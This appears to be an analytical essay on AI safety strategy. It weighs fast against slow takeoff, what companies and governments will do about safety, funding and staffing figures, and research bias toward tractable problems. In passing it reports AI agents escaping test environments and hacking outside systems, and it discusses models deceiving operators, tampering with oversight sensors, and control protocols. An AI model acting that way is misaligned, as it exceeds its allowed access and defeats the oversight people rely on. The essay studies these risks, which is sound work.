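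The arithmetic justifies setting fast-takeoff worlds aside if added work there would gain exactly nothing. But even a small chance of success can justify the work, because so few people would be working on the problem in a fast takeoff. Suppose a fast takeoff is 30% likely, success and failure are equally likely in a slow one, and the workforces are the same as in the earlier examples. Under the simplest assumptions about returns, added work is worth more in the fast world unless the chance of success there is below about 0.6%. Under the assumptions least favorable to the fast world, that cutoff is about 13%. A planner who puts the chance at 3% should therefore keep working on fast takeoffs under the simplest assumptions and drop them under the least favorable ones.

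### Playing to your outs

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) applies a strategy from the card game Magic: The Gathering to AI risk. A player's "outs" are the draws that could still win a losing game. A player who is far behind gains nothing by losing more slowly, so the best strategy is to work out which draws would win and play as if one will come, even if it is unlikely.

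If a slow takeoff is the only out, the rule seems to imply that planners should count on one. Ladish doesn't discuss takeoff speed, though, and the limits he sets make the rule hard to use in this way. He warns against betting on one clever scheme, because the world is more complicated than a card game. Planners also have to find a real out before they can play to it, and the search might take most of their time. In the comments, he said that he didn't know of any outs and was working on things that one might require.

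Ladish was responding to Yudkowsky's announcement on April 1, 2022, only half joking, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Yudkowsky thought humanity would almost certainly fail to survive AI but should keep improving its odds anyway. Ladish considered his strategy and Yudkowsky's identical and objected mainly to the name, which he found demotivating.

Several commenters thought the card game was a dangerous comparison, because a player knows what is in the deck and nobody knows all the ways to survive AI. One noted that an out might simply be the next few turns going less badly than expected, in which case ordinary good play beats almost any plan built around a particular card. A fast takeoff might turn out to be survivable for a reason nobody foresaw, and planners who had set it aside would be unprepared to take advantage of that.

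### Stacked assumptions

Yudkowsky's main warning was that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. They come across an unpleasant possibility, decide they are doomed if it is true, and plan as though it is false. Then they do the same with the next one. He wrote that if an expected-value argument ever justified this, it would do so only once.

Suppose a plan relies on five assumptions that are independent of each other and each 50% likely:

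| Assumption added to the plan | Futures the plan still fits |
| --- | --- |
| Takeoff lasts for years | 50% |
| Tests catch dangerous models | 25% |
| The leading developer stops when a test fails | 12.5% |
| Rivals don't overtake that developer | 6.3% |
| Governments hold everyone to the same rules | 3.1% |

Even if the plan always works when all five assumptions hold, it can't raise the overall chance of success by more than about three percentage points. Someone who has stopped questioning the assumptions will think the plan works. The five are probably related, though, since a slow takeoff gives governments more time to act. If each assumption after the first is 80% likely once the earlier ones hold, all five hold in about 20% of futures.

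A good plan can also depend on several unlikely things. Ladish expects that any successful plan will, and thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others probably won't happen. He distinguishes comfortable improbabilities from things that have to go right for people to survive. Planning around an assumption does no harm if people can't survive when it is false, but otherwise it neglects cases in which they could have survived. Assuming a slow takeoff is therefore harmless only if people can't survive a fast one, which is the point in dispute.

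### Assuming something for one project

A researcher who believes there is a 30% chance of a fast takeoff can still design a project for a slow one and count its benefits only in the other 70% of futures. Assuming a slow takeoff becomes a problem when it affects other decisions, for example if the researcher tells a government that it will have years to react, or a developer doesn't make an emergency plan.

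A recent essay on a different subject shows how to plan for worlds where AGI arrives late without assuming that it will. *FAQ* (TsviBT, 2026) argues for developing ways to choose or edit the genes of future children, so that some grow up intelligent enough to solve problems like alignment. This would take at least 15 years to help, and many people expect AGI sooner. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, it will probably arrive within seven years, but making the world safe in 40 years instead of 50 would still lower the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point, the chance that AGI arrives between those dates.

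TsviBT also calls very short timelines "pretty intractable". TsviBT says people should still try to help in those cases, but should consider intractability when setting priorities. The same approach works for takeoff speed. A planner can judge that a project would help little in a fast takeoff without pretending that fast takeoffs are unlikely.

In the discussion of Kidd's grant, another commenter argued that anyone who justifies alignment work by assuming a slow takeoff should openly say they chose the work because it seemed tractable, not because it mattered. Others found that wording unfair to researchers who are simply unsure about takeoff speed. Researchers could instead add one sentence stating the assumption and how likely they think it is, so that readers don't mistake it for a forecast.

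### What does "hopeless" rest on?

One basis for thinking fast-takeoff worlds are nearly hopeless is the technical claim that alignment is too hard to solve without years of experience with very capable systems. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building rockets and securing computers, where designs that look good on paper usually fail. In his view, a plan that seems 40% likely to work has practically no chance. In a September 2025 post, he and two co-authors were still explaining why MIRI is highly confident that alignment is difficult.

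A claim that strong tends to count against slow takeoffs as well. TsviBT compares solving alignment in 15 years to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon in that time, and suggests that even 50 years might not be enough. If so, a ten-year takeoff is almost as hopeless as a ten-day one, and there is little reason to prefer working on it. To write off only fast takeoffs, a planner has to believe that the difficulty falls within a certain range. In the earlier two-world example, that means believing the problem needs well over 1,000 researcher-years but has a fair chance of needing less than 100,000.

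Pessimists can also change the kind of work they do rather than the world they plan for. MIRI announced in 2024 that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research.

Sometimes "hopeless" means only that nobody knows what to do. Kidd funded basic research partly as insurance against an intelligence explosion, but admitted in the comments to being unsure which research would help most in a fast takeoff. Methods that provably work the first time might be crucial, or the field might need to do the same work faster. Not knowing what would help is a reason to spend more on finding out, at least until a serious search has failed.

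In other cases the claim is just a very low estimate, and then the chance that the estimate is wrong can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose a planner's best guess is that people have a 0.01% chance of success in a fast takeoff, but the planner allows some possibility that the real chance is 10%. The table shows the value of added work for the fast world relative to a slow world where success and failure are equally likely, with a 30% probability of a fast takeoff:

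| Probability that the real chance is 10% | Simplest assumptions | Assumptions least favorable to the fast world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 4.6 | 0.24 |

Under the simplest assumptions, a doubt of about 6% is enough to make work on the two worlds equally valuable. Under the least favorable assumptions, work on the slow world remains more valuable even if the planner is sure that the real chance is 10%. Planners should not adjust an estimate of 1% for doubt if it already averages over the possibility of being wrong, because that would count the same doubt twice.

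Yudkowsky would object that surprises in a hard engineering problem usually make it harder. That is probably true, but if the estimated chance of success is already 0.01%, a bad surprise can lower it by at most 0.01 percentage points, while a rare good one could raise it by ten.

Yudkowsky's measure of progress can mislead a planner comparing worlds. He counts "dignity" in log-odds, so doubling the odds of survival earns the same credit in a nearly hopeless world as in an evenly balanced one, where it raises the probability of survival far more. He explained in the comments that log-odds were a short-term guide while chances are still very low, and that the long-term aim was to raise the probability itself. A funder choosing between fast-takeoff and slow-takeoff worlds should use the probability.

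### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks people could handle AI terribly and still get a good outcome. He called this "success without dignity" in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky and repeated the view in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He thinks humanity is handling AI about as badly as it can, but still puts the odds of a good outcome at roughly 50/50. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, who cofounded it.

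In his scenario, the first AI systems at about human level have some bad motives but can't take over, and fairly simple safeguards are enough to get useful work out of them. Within a few months they do thousands or even millions of person-years of work on alignment, measuring the risks, making agreements between rivals enforceable and catching dangerous AI. A million person-years in three months would take four million AI workers, each as productive as a person.

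Karnofsky says he has tried and failed to understand why others put humanity at the flat bottom of the logistic success curve. He guesses that they expect any advanced AI to pursue some goal ruthlessly, which would make anything short of near-perfect alignment fatal. He thinks an AI can have many faults without trying to seize power.

Karnofsky's scenario doesn't require a slow takeoff. In 2023 he thought that AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it within months, and that this could be long enough. But if AI passes through the human range in a few days, there is hardly any time for the useful work. In the discussion of Kidd's grant, the commenter who thought a fast takeoff would be fatal made the same objection, that weaker AI can't solve alignment for us if takeoff is fast. "Fast takeoff" covers both cases, but Karnofsky's argument is much stronger for a takeoff that lasts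 six months than for one that lasts a week.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, worried that a very fast takeoff could put one group far ahead of everyone else. Karnofsky replied that the leader might be one of the more careful companies, and that a later, reckless group would have fewer resources. He expects the side with most of the resources to win, as it usually has. This is reassuring only if the leading AI is aligned, since the same reasoning implies that a misaligned system would win if it got ahead first.

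Karnofsky's 50/50 estimate also covers all takeoff speeds. If slow takeoffs are 70% likely and go well 70% of the time, they account for 49 of those 50 percentage points. That leaves one point for fast takeoffs, which would then go well only about 3% of the time. So someone could accept his overall odds and still think fast takeoffs are nearly hopeless.

### Preparing for a fast takeoff anyway

In an earlier interview quoted in Good Ventures' *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Karnofsky said much of the case for planning ahead and starting hard research now depends on AI moving faster than anyone expects. A takeoff lasting several months would leave people some time to act, but little time to decide what to do.

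For example, developers could choose safety problems for AI workers in advance and prepare ways to check the answers. In a three-month takeoff, spending three weeks on this would use almost a quarter of the time. Karnofsky has also argued that a line of research should be easier to hand over to AI if people have already made progress on it.

Security would matter too. If a careful developer is three months ahead and a rival steals its model, the developer could lose most of that lead immediately. Karnofsky thinks even imperfect security could help if it makes a theft take months.

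Developers also need to decide beforehand how they will respond to a warning. In a scenario Yudkowsky imagined, a researcher finds signs that a model may be planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what they can do, and nobody knows. They carry on because the evidence is uncertain and rivals are close behind. Better detection might have changed that outcome only if the company had already agreed what evidence would make it stop and who could give the order.

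Most of this would help little in a takeoff that lasts a few days. The outcome would depend on any monitors and stopping systems that already worked, and on how well developers had aligned the system before takeoff began. Basic research might improve that alignment, but as Kidd's uncertainty shows, even its funders can't yet say which kind of research would.

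## Will companies and governments solve the safety problems of a slow takeoff anyway?

A major argument for prioritizing fast takeoffs is that other people will do most of the safety work in a slow one, perhaps hundreds of times as much as today's safety field has done. But a large workforce could spend its time on the problems customers complain about and do very little about the rest. So a funder needs to know which problems companies and governments will solve without help, as well as how many people they will hire.

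### What industry will do by default

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in 2022 that if takeoff is fast, AI takeover will never look much more likely to most people than it did at the time, so the people already worried about catastrophe will do most of the alignment research. They can pick a technical problem and try to solve it, as in any other field. If takeoff is slow, many alignment problems will first appear in products too weak to cause a catastrophe, and the companies selling those products will assign many people to work on the problems. Those people may be less cautious than today's safety researchers, or plan less far ahead. Shlegeris concluded that safety researchers should work out what the companies will leave undone and start on that.

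His example was proposals for using AI to help people check AI's work, for instance by having two systems debate an answer. He came to think that developers would use simple versions of these methods anyway, so he saw the proposals more as forecasts than as inventions. He was less sure that developers would take the methods as far as they could go. The monitoring that OpenAI now runs on its agents fits this prediction fairly well, but OpenAI extended it to all its reinforcement learning only after its models had attacked another company.

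The value of a safety project depends on how likely industry is to solve the problem anyway. Suppose industry has a 95% chance of solving one problem without help and a 20% chance of solving another. A project with an independent 1% chance of solving either one raises the chance of a solution by 0.05 percentage points for the first and 0.8 for the second, 16 times as much. In a slow takeoff, a researcher who misjudges what companies will do can therefore spend most of a career on good technical work that makes little difference.

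Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replied that some work can't wait for the larger workforce. No one can steer developers toward a safer kind of AI without knowing well in advance which kind is safer. A proof that current methods can never produce a safe human-level AI would be much more useful today than in five years. New ideas also take a long time to spread. Evolution and plate tectonics took decades to become generally accepted, and every group able to train a dangerous AI would have to accept and apply what the safety field learned. If Byrnes is right, the expectation that industry will work on a problem is a good reason to leave it alone only if people can solve it quickly once they start.

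Greenblatt thought Shlegeris's argument depended on whether failures typical of agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals over many steps, appear early. If AI products had only answered questions until shortly before they became dangerous, companies would have had plenty of practice handling wrong answers but none handling systems that act on their own. The condition that agent failures appear early now looks largely met. Besides OpenAI's incidents, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But these reports cover only failures that developers could see, so they would not include a model that successfully hid a long-term plan.

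The machine learning researcher David Krueger objected to a different part of the argument. He wrote that, by most reasonable definitions of alignment, people who are not motivated by catastrophic risk already do most of the research. One could count only work on methods that will still apply to superintelligent systems, but Krueger thought it was far from obvious which methods those were. One could also count only research by people who are motivated by catastrophic risk, but then the claim that they do most of it becomes circular. Another participant disagreed and asked for examples.

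If Krueger is right, fast takeoffs are less neglected than the earlier examples assume, because ordinary research by companies and universities would help there too. If that research raised the total for a fast takeoff from 1,000 researcher-years to 5,000, working on the fast world would be about 9 times as valuable as working on the slow one, down from 43 times, using the working estimate of a 30% probability of a fast takeoff.

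Ordinary research might also help with neither. Another commenter imagined engineers making a self-driving car behave by adding a thousand separate patches. Each patch would fix one thing about driving, such as whether the car looks at street signs, but nobody would learn from it how to align a different system. A slow takeoff could produce a lot of work like this.

### What companies have reason to fix

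Companies have good reason to fix problems that drive away customers or get them sued. If a coding agent deletes a client's files, the client will soon stop using it. Unreliable products are therefore the slow-takeoff problem that needs the least outside help.

The strength of this incentive depends on who can see the problem. One reply to Shlegeris used Facebook's news feed as an example. Users dislike a feed full of clickbait, so the company changes what the feed promotes. Echo chambers are harder to deal with because each user's own feed looks fine to them, but people notice the effect on everyone else and complain. If the feed has an effect that nobody notices or traces back to it, the company has no reason to change anything.

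Hidden misalignment is an extreme case, because customers, developers and regulators may all think the product is good. Developers have a reason to look for it, since a model that turned on its developer would ruin the company too. But that reason motivates executives only as far as they believe in the danger. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a September 29, 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The harm those warnings concerned was far easier to picture than a scheming model.

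Harm to outsiders is a different problem, because a company can see the risk clearly and still find it cheaper to do nothing. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $5 billion on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard would save the world $20 billion on average. But the company can't lose more than its entire value, so the safeguard would save it at most $1 billion on average, and a company that cares only about its own value won't buy it. Liability works well for small harms such as deleted files, but it works badly for catastrophes because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds what it is worth.

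AI companies have a financial incentive to race. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as a business plan that depends on building AI that improves AI. By this reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed, and it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, so other developers are unlikely to be more willing to slow down alone.

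A company may also gain from concentration of power, at least if it holds that power itself. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual attempt to deal with this. The company has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control a separate company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally.

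This structure protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to cut safety spending. It does much less for everyone outside the company, who would have no vote on how it used an AI far more capable than anyone else's. No company can be expected to solve that problem, because the problem is the company's own success. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Companies with ordinary boards don't have even the protection from investors.

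Some dangers aren't caused by any one company. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, each business sensibly replaces expensive workers with cheap AI, and the harm comes from all of them doing it. Customer complaints and lawsuits would not give any single developer a reason to stop.

### Barnett's case for an attentive society

Governments could make companies fix safety problems they otherwise wouldn't. Barnett (2023) argues in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that they probably will. He criticizes "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the idea that society will ignore AI risk until it is too late unless the safety field does something drastic. By November 2023, AI had barely affected the economy, but the United States already had an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, and leading scientists had signed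 a public warning about extinction. Barnett thought the timing showed that impressive language models had caused most of this, rather than a special push by the safety field. He expected rules to become stricter as AI became more powerful.

He also forecast a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. He put the chance at 75% to 94% if AI transforms the world before then. Such rules might require testing a model in a simulation, questioning it after altering its weights, or using another model as a lie detector.

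Barnett advised working to make regulation good instead of worrying about whether it would happen. He argued that lawmakers can easily get technology wrong, citing the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to get around copy protection even for people who infringed no copyright, and which may have discouraged research on cryptography. He wanted careful, expert advice to policymakers and was skeptical of broad public campaigns. He also wanted the safety field to look for problems that society won't solve by default, and suggested that one might be gradual, long-term drift in the values of AI systems.

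Several readers thought Barnett was relying on a trend that had barely begun. One pointed out that the declaration from the British summit was vague and hardly mentioned control of AI. Others credited much of the recent push to people worried about catastrophic risk, so it might fade if those people moved on. One reader expected Barnett's forecast to come true but still thought that finding and fixing deception would be mostly unsolved in 2035. A government can require companies to test for deception even if no one has a test that works.

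A reader also complained that the forecast could not show what would happen without the safety field, because the field will be lobbying throughout. Barnett replied that it was relatively pointless to predict a world in which the field does nothing. He is right for a single funder, because other funders' work will happen anyway. But if the whole field were deciding whether to leave regulation to others, it would need a forecast of what would happen without its work, which Barnett declined to make.

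Events since 2023 support Barnett's predictions about attention more than his predictions about rules. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. In 2026, after the industry's worst run of safety failures up to then, the American government asked companies to police themselves. Barnett's forecast has eight years left to run, but regulation has not steadily tightened so far.

### How many people and how much money?

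*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the best recent count of the safety field, estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. It counts teams and organizations that specialize in safety, estimating their size from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta account for only 90 of the technical staff. Government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States have about 135 people across technical and non-technical work, 75 of them at the UK AI Security Institute.

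These figures are probably too low. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising as more organizations were found, and suggested that the current count might be missing a third to a half of the field. Another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. The count also leaves out engineers who spend some of their time on safety. According to the wiki page *Safety Research & Resources*, the career advice group 80,000 Hours estimates that several thousand people work on major AI risks, including those in universities and at the big AI companies. Krueger would presumably prefer that broader count.

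Even the broader count is small compared with the industry. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026) described investment in safety jobs as a rounding error compared with the money going into more powerful systems. This comparison also relied on a rough estimate of staffing, since companies rarely say where safety work ends and product work begins.

Philanthropic spending is easier to track. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose estimates add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. They also define "safety" broadly. More than half of the 2026 total is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is allocating to catastrophic risks. Another $250 million comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose program also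 covers biological defenses and AI's effects on young people. The foundation had not published a list of these grants by November. Without those two funders, the total is still expected to rise from $157 million in 2025 to about $600 million in 2026.

Forecasts of giving can be far too high or too low. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview Philanthropy's 2026 total by doubling its growth from January to June, which gives about $354 million. The November version puts the total at $200 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund underestimated its main 2026 round, expecting to give $14 million to $28 million but recommending $63 million.

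| | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical safety staff, 2025 | about 600 | Specialist teams in companies, government, universities and nonprofits |
| Other safety staff, 2025 | about 500 | Policy, governance, forecasting and advocacy |
| Philanthropy, 2025 | $566 million | Listed funders, with some double counting |
| Philanthropy, 2026 (expected) | $1.85 billion | The same, including some work on other catastrophic risks |
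| UK Alignment Project | over £27 million | A pooled fund for alignment research, from government, companies and donors |
| Anthropic's computing commitments | about $800 billion | Computing power for all purposes, over more than one year |

The last row comes from Mowshowitz's reading of the Anthropic filing. Spread over ten years, the company's $800 billion commitment to computing power comes to $80 billion a year, or 43 times what all 13 funders expect to give in 2026. The comparison exaggerates the gap in research, because Anthropic will use much of that computing power to serve customers and some of it for safety. But it suggests how little philanthropy can do by spending alone if companies choose not to help.

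For a slow takeoff, growth rates matter more than current totals. Technical safety staff grew by about 21% a year. A commenter on the count estimated that the number of people improving AI capabilities was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If both trends continue, the ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff will halve every five to ten years.

The earlier examples assumed that a slow takeoff would get 100,000 researcher-years of safety work. If 600 people work on safety today and their number keeps growing by 21% a year, they will do only about 16,000 researcher-years in ten years. Reaching 100,000 would take growth of roughly 58% a year. If the slow world gets 16,000 researcher-years, and a fast takeoff is still 30% likely and gets 1,000, the fast world's advantage under the simplest assumptions falls from a factor of 43 to about 7.

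There are good reasons to expect faster growth than that. Philanthropic funding more than tripled in one year, AI could do some of the research, and companies may hire heavily after more incidents. But a funder who assumes a hundredfold difference between the two worlds is still counting on a large change in the trend.

Funding sources also matter, because funders whose wealth depends on AI companies may do little about problems those companies profit from. By default, Coefficient Giving donates its stakes in for-profit AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its policy grants independent of such interests. Astralis, another large funder, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it seems unlikely to fund work on, say, the dangers of OpenAI becoming too powerful.

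### What public attention had produced by December 2026

In the United States, attention has mostly led to voluntary agreements. An executive order in June 2026 led to a framework under which companies can give the government their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). Testing before release could catch a product that helps people make weapons or break into computers, but it would not have prevented OpenAI's July attack, because that happened during an internal test.

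The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on September 29, covers development as well as release. As Mascellino describes it, the accord has four layers. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, looking for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these measures work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees everything and receives the reports.

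The companies later agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
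| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet as a committee and check that the company is keeping its commitments |

The outside auditor is probably the most valuable item. OpenAI already had people who gave internal warnings, and executives could ignore them. An auditor who reports to the board is harder to ignore, although the company still chooses and pays the auditor. The deadline for hiring one is December 31, but there is no deadline for finishing the first audit and no legal penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Amodei called it "a start".

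The accord also covers only its signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft have not signed it, and no Chinese developer has either. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new public movement called Team Human, which goes much further and demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

The European Union has gone further. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked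 other systems.

For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. Adding that to its possible losses would hardly change its decision in the example of the $5 billion safeguard. Losing the European market could, so the power to restrict access is likely to matter more. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law exempts research, which might leave the Commission with no power over these tests. If they are right, the law is weakest during development, when a dangerous system would first exist.

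Britain's main contribution is research. The UK AI Security Institute had the largest technical team in the 2025 count, with 50 staff to Anthropic's 40. It also runs the Alignment Project, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The project can fund work on hidden misalignment that no customer is asking for. Its £27 million is small for a problem this hard, but it is a counterexample to the idea that governments will respond only to visible harm.

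The table gives a rough judgment of how far these measures reach.

| Problem | A company's own reason to fix it | What governments' efforts add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliable products | Strong | A little, and little more is needed |
| AI agents attacking outsiders | Moderate, but weak for the largest harms | A good deal, if the EU can apply its powers to testing |
| Hidden misalignment | Depends on whether executives believe in it | Some research money, and auditors who may not have a good test |
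| Racing | Negative for a company that slows down alone | Almost nothing |
| Concentration of power | Negative for the company that gains it | Board oversight inside companies, but no say for outsiders |

Philanthropists are trying to fill some of the gap in efforts to curb racing between AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who provides $34 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among his priorities. The fund is also offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting rival AI companies to inspect one another's security before they deploy new systems. Shlegeris's argument supports this kind of work, because companies that distrust one another are unlikely to start it themselves.

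Work on a neglected slow-takeoff problem can be worth as much as work on a fast-takeoff one. If a fast takeoff is 30% likely and returns are logarithmic, with equal *k*, an extra researcher-year is worth more on the slow-takeoff problem as long as that problem would otherwise get less than about 2.3 times as much work as the fast-takeoff one. Product reliability will get far more than that, but concentration of power may not. Forethought, which has studied how a small group could use AI to seize power, had about eight staff in the 2025 count. Ten groups of that size working on the problem throughout a ten-year takeoff would do 800 researcher-years of work, less than the earlier examples assumed for a fast takeoff as a whole.

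## Does research drift toward slow takeoff because it is easier to study?

Safety researchers may be drawn to problems on which they can make visible progress. If those problems matter mostly in slow takeoffs, the field could end up preparing for slow takeoffs without anyone deciding that it should.

This would be a case of the streetlight effect. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

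### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, claims that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy to study. He mostly takes this for granted, linking to earlier arguments for it, and tries to explain how it happened.

He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of funding. Alice works on getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when people can't check its answers. She learns why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other. He has some small results to show, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. They can see that he is producing something, even though nobody can easily measure whether it makes human survival more likely.

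This selection effect can be strong. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between an easy problem and a hard one. Each year, 80% of those on the easy problem get enough results to stay, compared with 30% of those on the hard one. After three years, about 26 people remain on the easy problem and one or two on the hard one. The split would be the same whether the easy problem was worthless or vital, so the popularity of a line of research is weak evidence of its value. Wentworth grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

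Companies also select for beliefs that suit their plans. In Wentworth's example, a chief executive wants to win the race to AGI but also needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while another holds views that can be stretched to allow it. The chief executive adopts the second adviser's views, perhaps sincerely, and the company's version of them becomes even friendlier to racing. Belief in a slow, continuous takeoff is convenient in the same way, because it lets a company describe each new model as a small step from which everyone can learn.

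Wentworth also thinks individual researchers flinch from hard problems. For example, a researcher might notice that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide its failures. She can't see where to begin, so she goes back to something easier and justifies it later. She may say her work is meant for near-term AI, which will then solve the harder problems. More often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

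He puts much of the blame on recruiting through university effective altruism clubs, and wants people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc to work in a community mostly separate from the current field. This is the weakest part of the post. One later review says he got the technical background of scholars at MATS, a large training program, wrong, and objects to his attributing disagreement to other people's lack of ability. The selection argument doesn't depend on these claims, though, because it would apply equally to a field of physicists.

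### From easy problems to slow takeoff

Experiments on current models help only if later systems resemble those models, and a slow takeoff gives researchers more time to check whether they still do. A field that rewards experiments therefore rewards work that tends to be useful in slow takeoffs, whatever its researchers believe about takeoff speed.

Sometimes the assumption is explicit. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes the reasoning behind each line of technical work. The largest is iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model step by step until its outputs look right. According to the review, supporters of this approach assume that large language models (LLMs) might scale to AGI and that "things are generally smooth".

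If a software explosion begins with LLMs, though, its first AI researchers will be systems that people have already studied, however quickly their successors improve. Experiments can help establish whether those first systems are trustworthy enough to work on the next ones. So research on current models applies to the beginning of a fast takeoff but not to the rest. Near-term AI might then solve the harder problems, but as in Karnofsky's scenario, that depends on takeoff lasting months rather than days.

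### If the next AI is a different kind

The worst case for current research is a takeoff that doesn't start from LLMs, which Byrnes (2025) expects in *Foom & Doom 1*. He estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance treat LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He thinks LLMs will never get there, and that someone will eventually discover a learning method closer to the human brain's. His main evidence is the brain itself, because a single design that evolved on the savannah enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets, and nobody yet knows how it works.

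Byrnes expects progress to be extremely quick once this method does anything impressive. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions in the *AI 2027* scenario. It might take two years at most, or no time at all if a single training run crosses the whole gap. Training could need only about one gaming graphics card. In a July 2026 note, he argues that much of LLMs' long history of small improvements comes from their dependence on huge amounts of data and computing power, so a brain-like AI would have no such history.

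His two years begin when the new method still looks irrelevant, well before human-level AI. The takeoff from human level to far beyond it would therefore take less than two years. It also wouldn't need AI that improves itself, so the estimates of *r* for LLM research have little bearing on it.

If Byrnes is right, several kinds of work lose most of their value:

- Rules based on large data centers would miss most of the danger, since tens of thousands of groups could train the new AI.
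- Tests of what an AI can do would mean less, because it keeps learning and could work out later what it failed to do in the test.
- Plans to have the new AI help with alignment would come too late. By the time it was good enough to help, inventing superintelligence would be the easier task.
- Campaigns against LLMs could backfire, because researchers looking for a replacement can say that they dislike LLMs too.

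The table combines Arb Research's staff estimates with a rough judgment of how much of each kind of work would survive.

| Work | Estimated full-time staff | What would survive if Byrnes is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative alignment | more than 500 | Little |
| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 | Some methods, few findings |
| Filters, monitors and other safeguards | more than 100 | General security practice |
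| Monitoring of written reasoning | 10–100 | Little, unless the new AI also reasons in text |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 5–50 | Some principles, few of the current protocols |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of how minds form concepts) | 1–10 | Probably most of it |
| Safety of brain-like AI | 1–5 | Nearly all |

Even a small chance that Byrnes is right could justify more work on his scenario. Suppose five people prepare for brain-like AI and 600 for everything else. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability (*k*), an extra person does more good on brain-like AI if its probability is above about 0.8%. If the work is a tenth as tractable, which seems plausible for a technology nobody has invented, that threshold rises to about 8%. These figures are only rough guides for such a small field.

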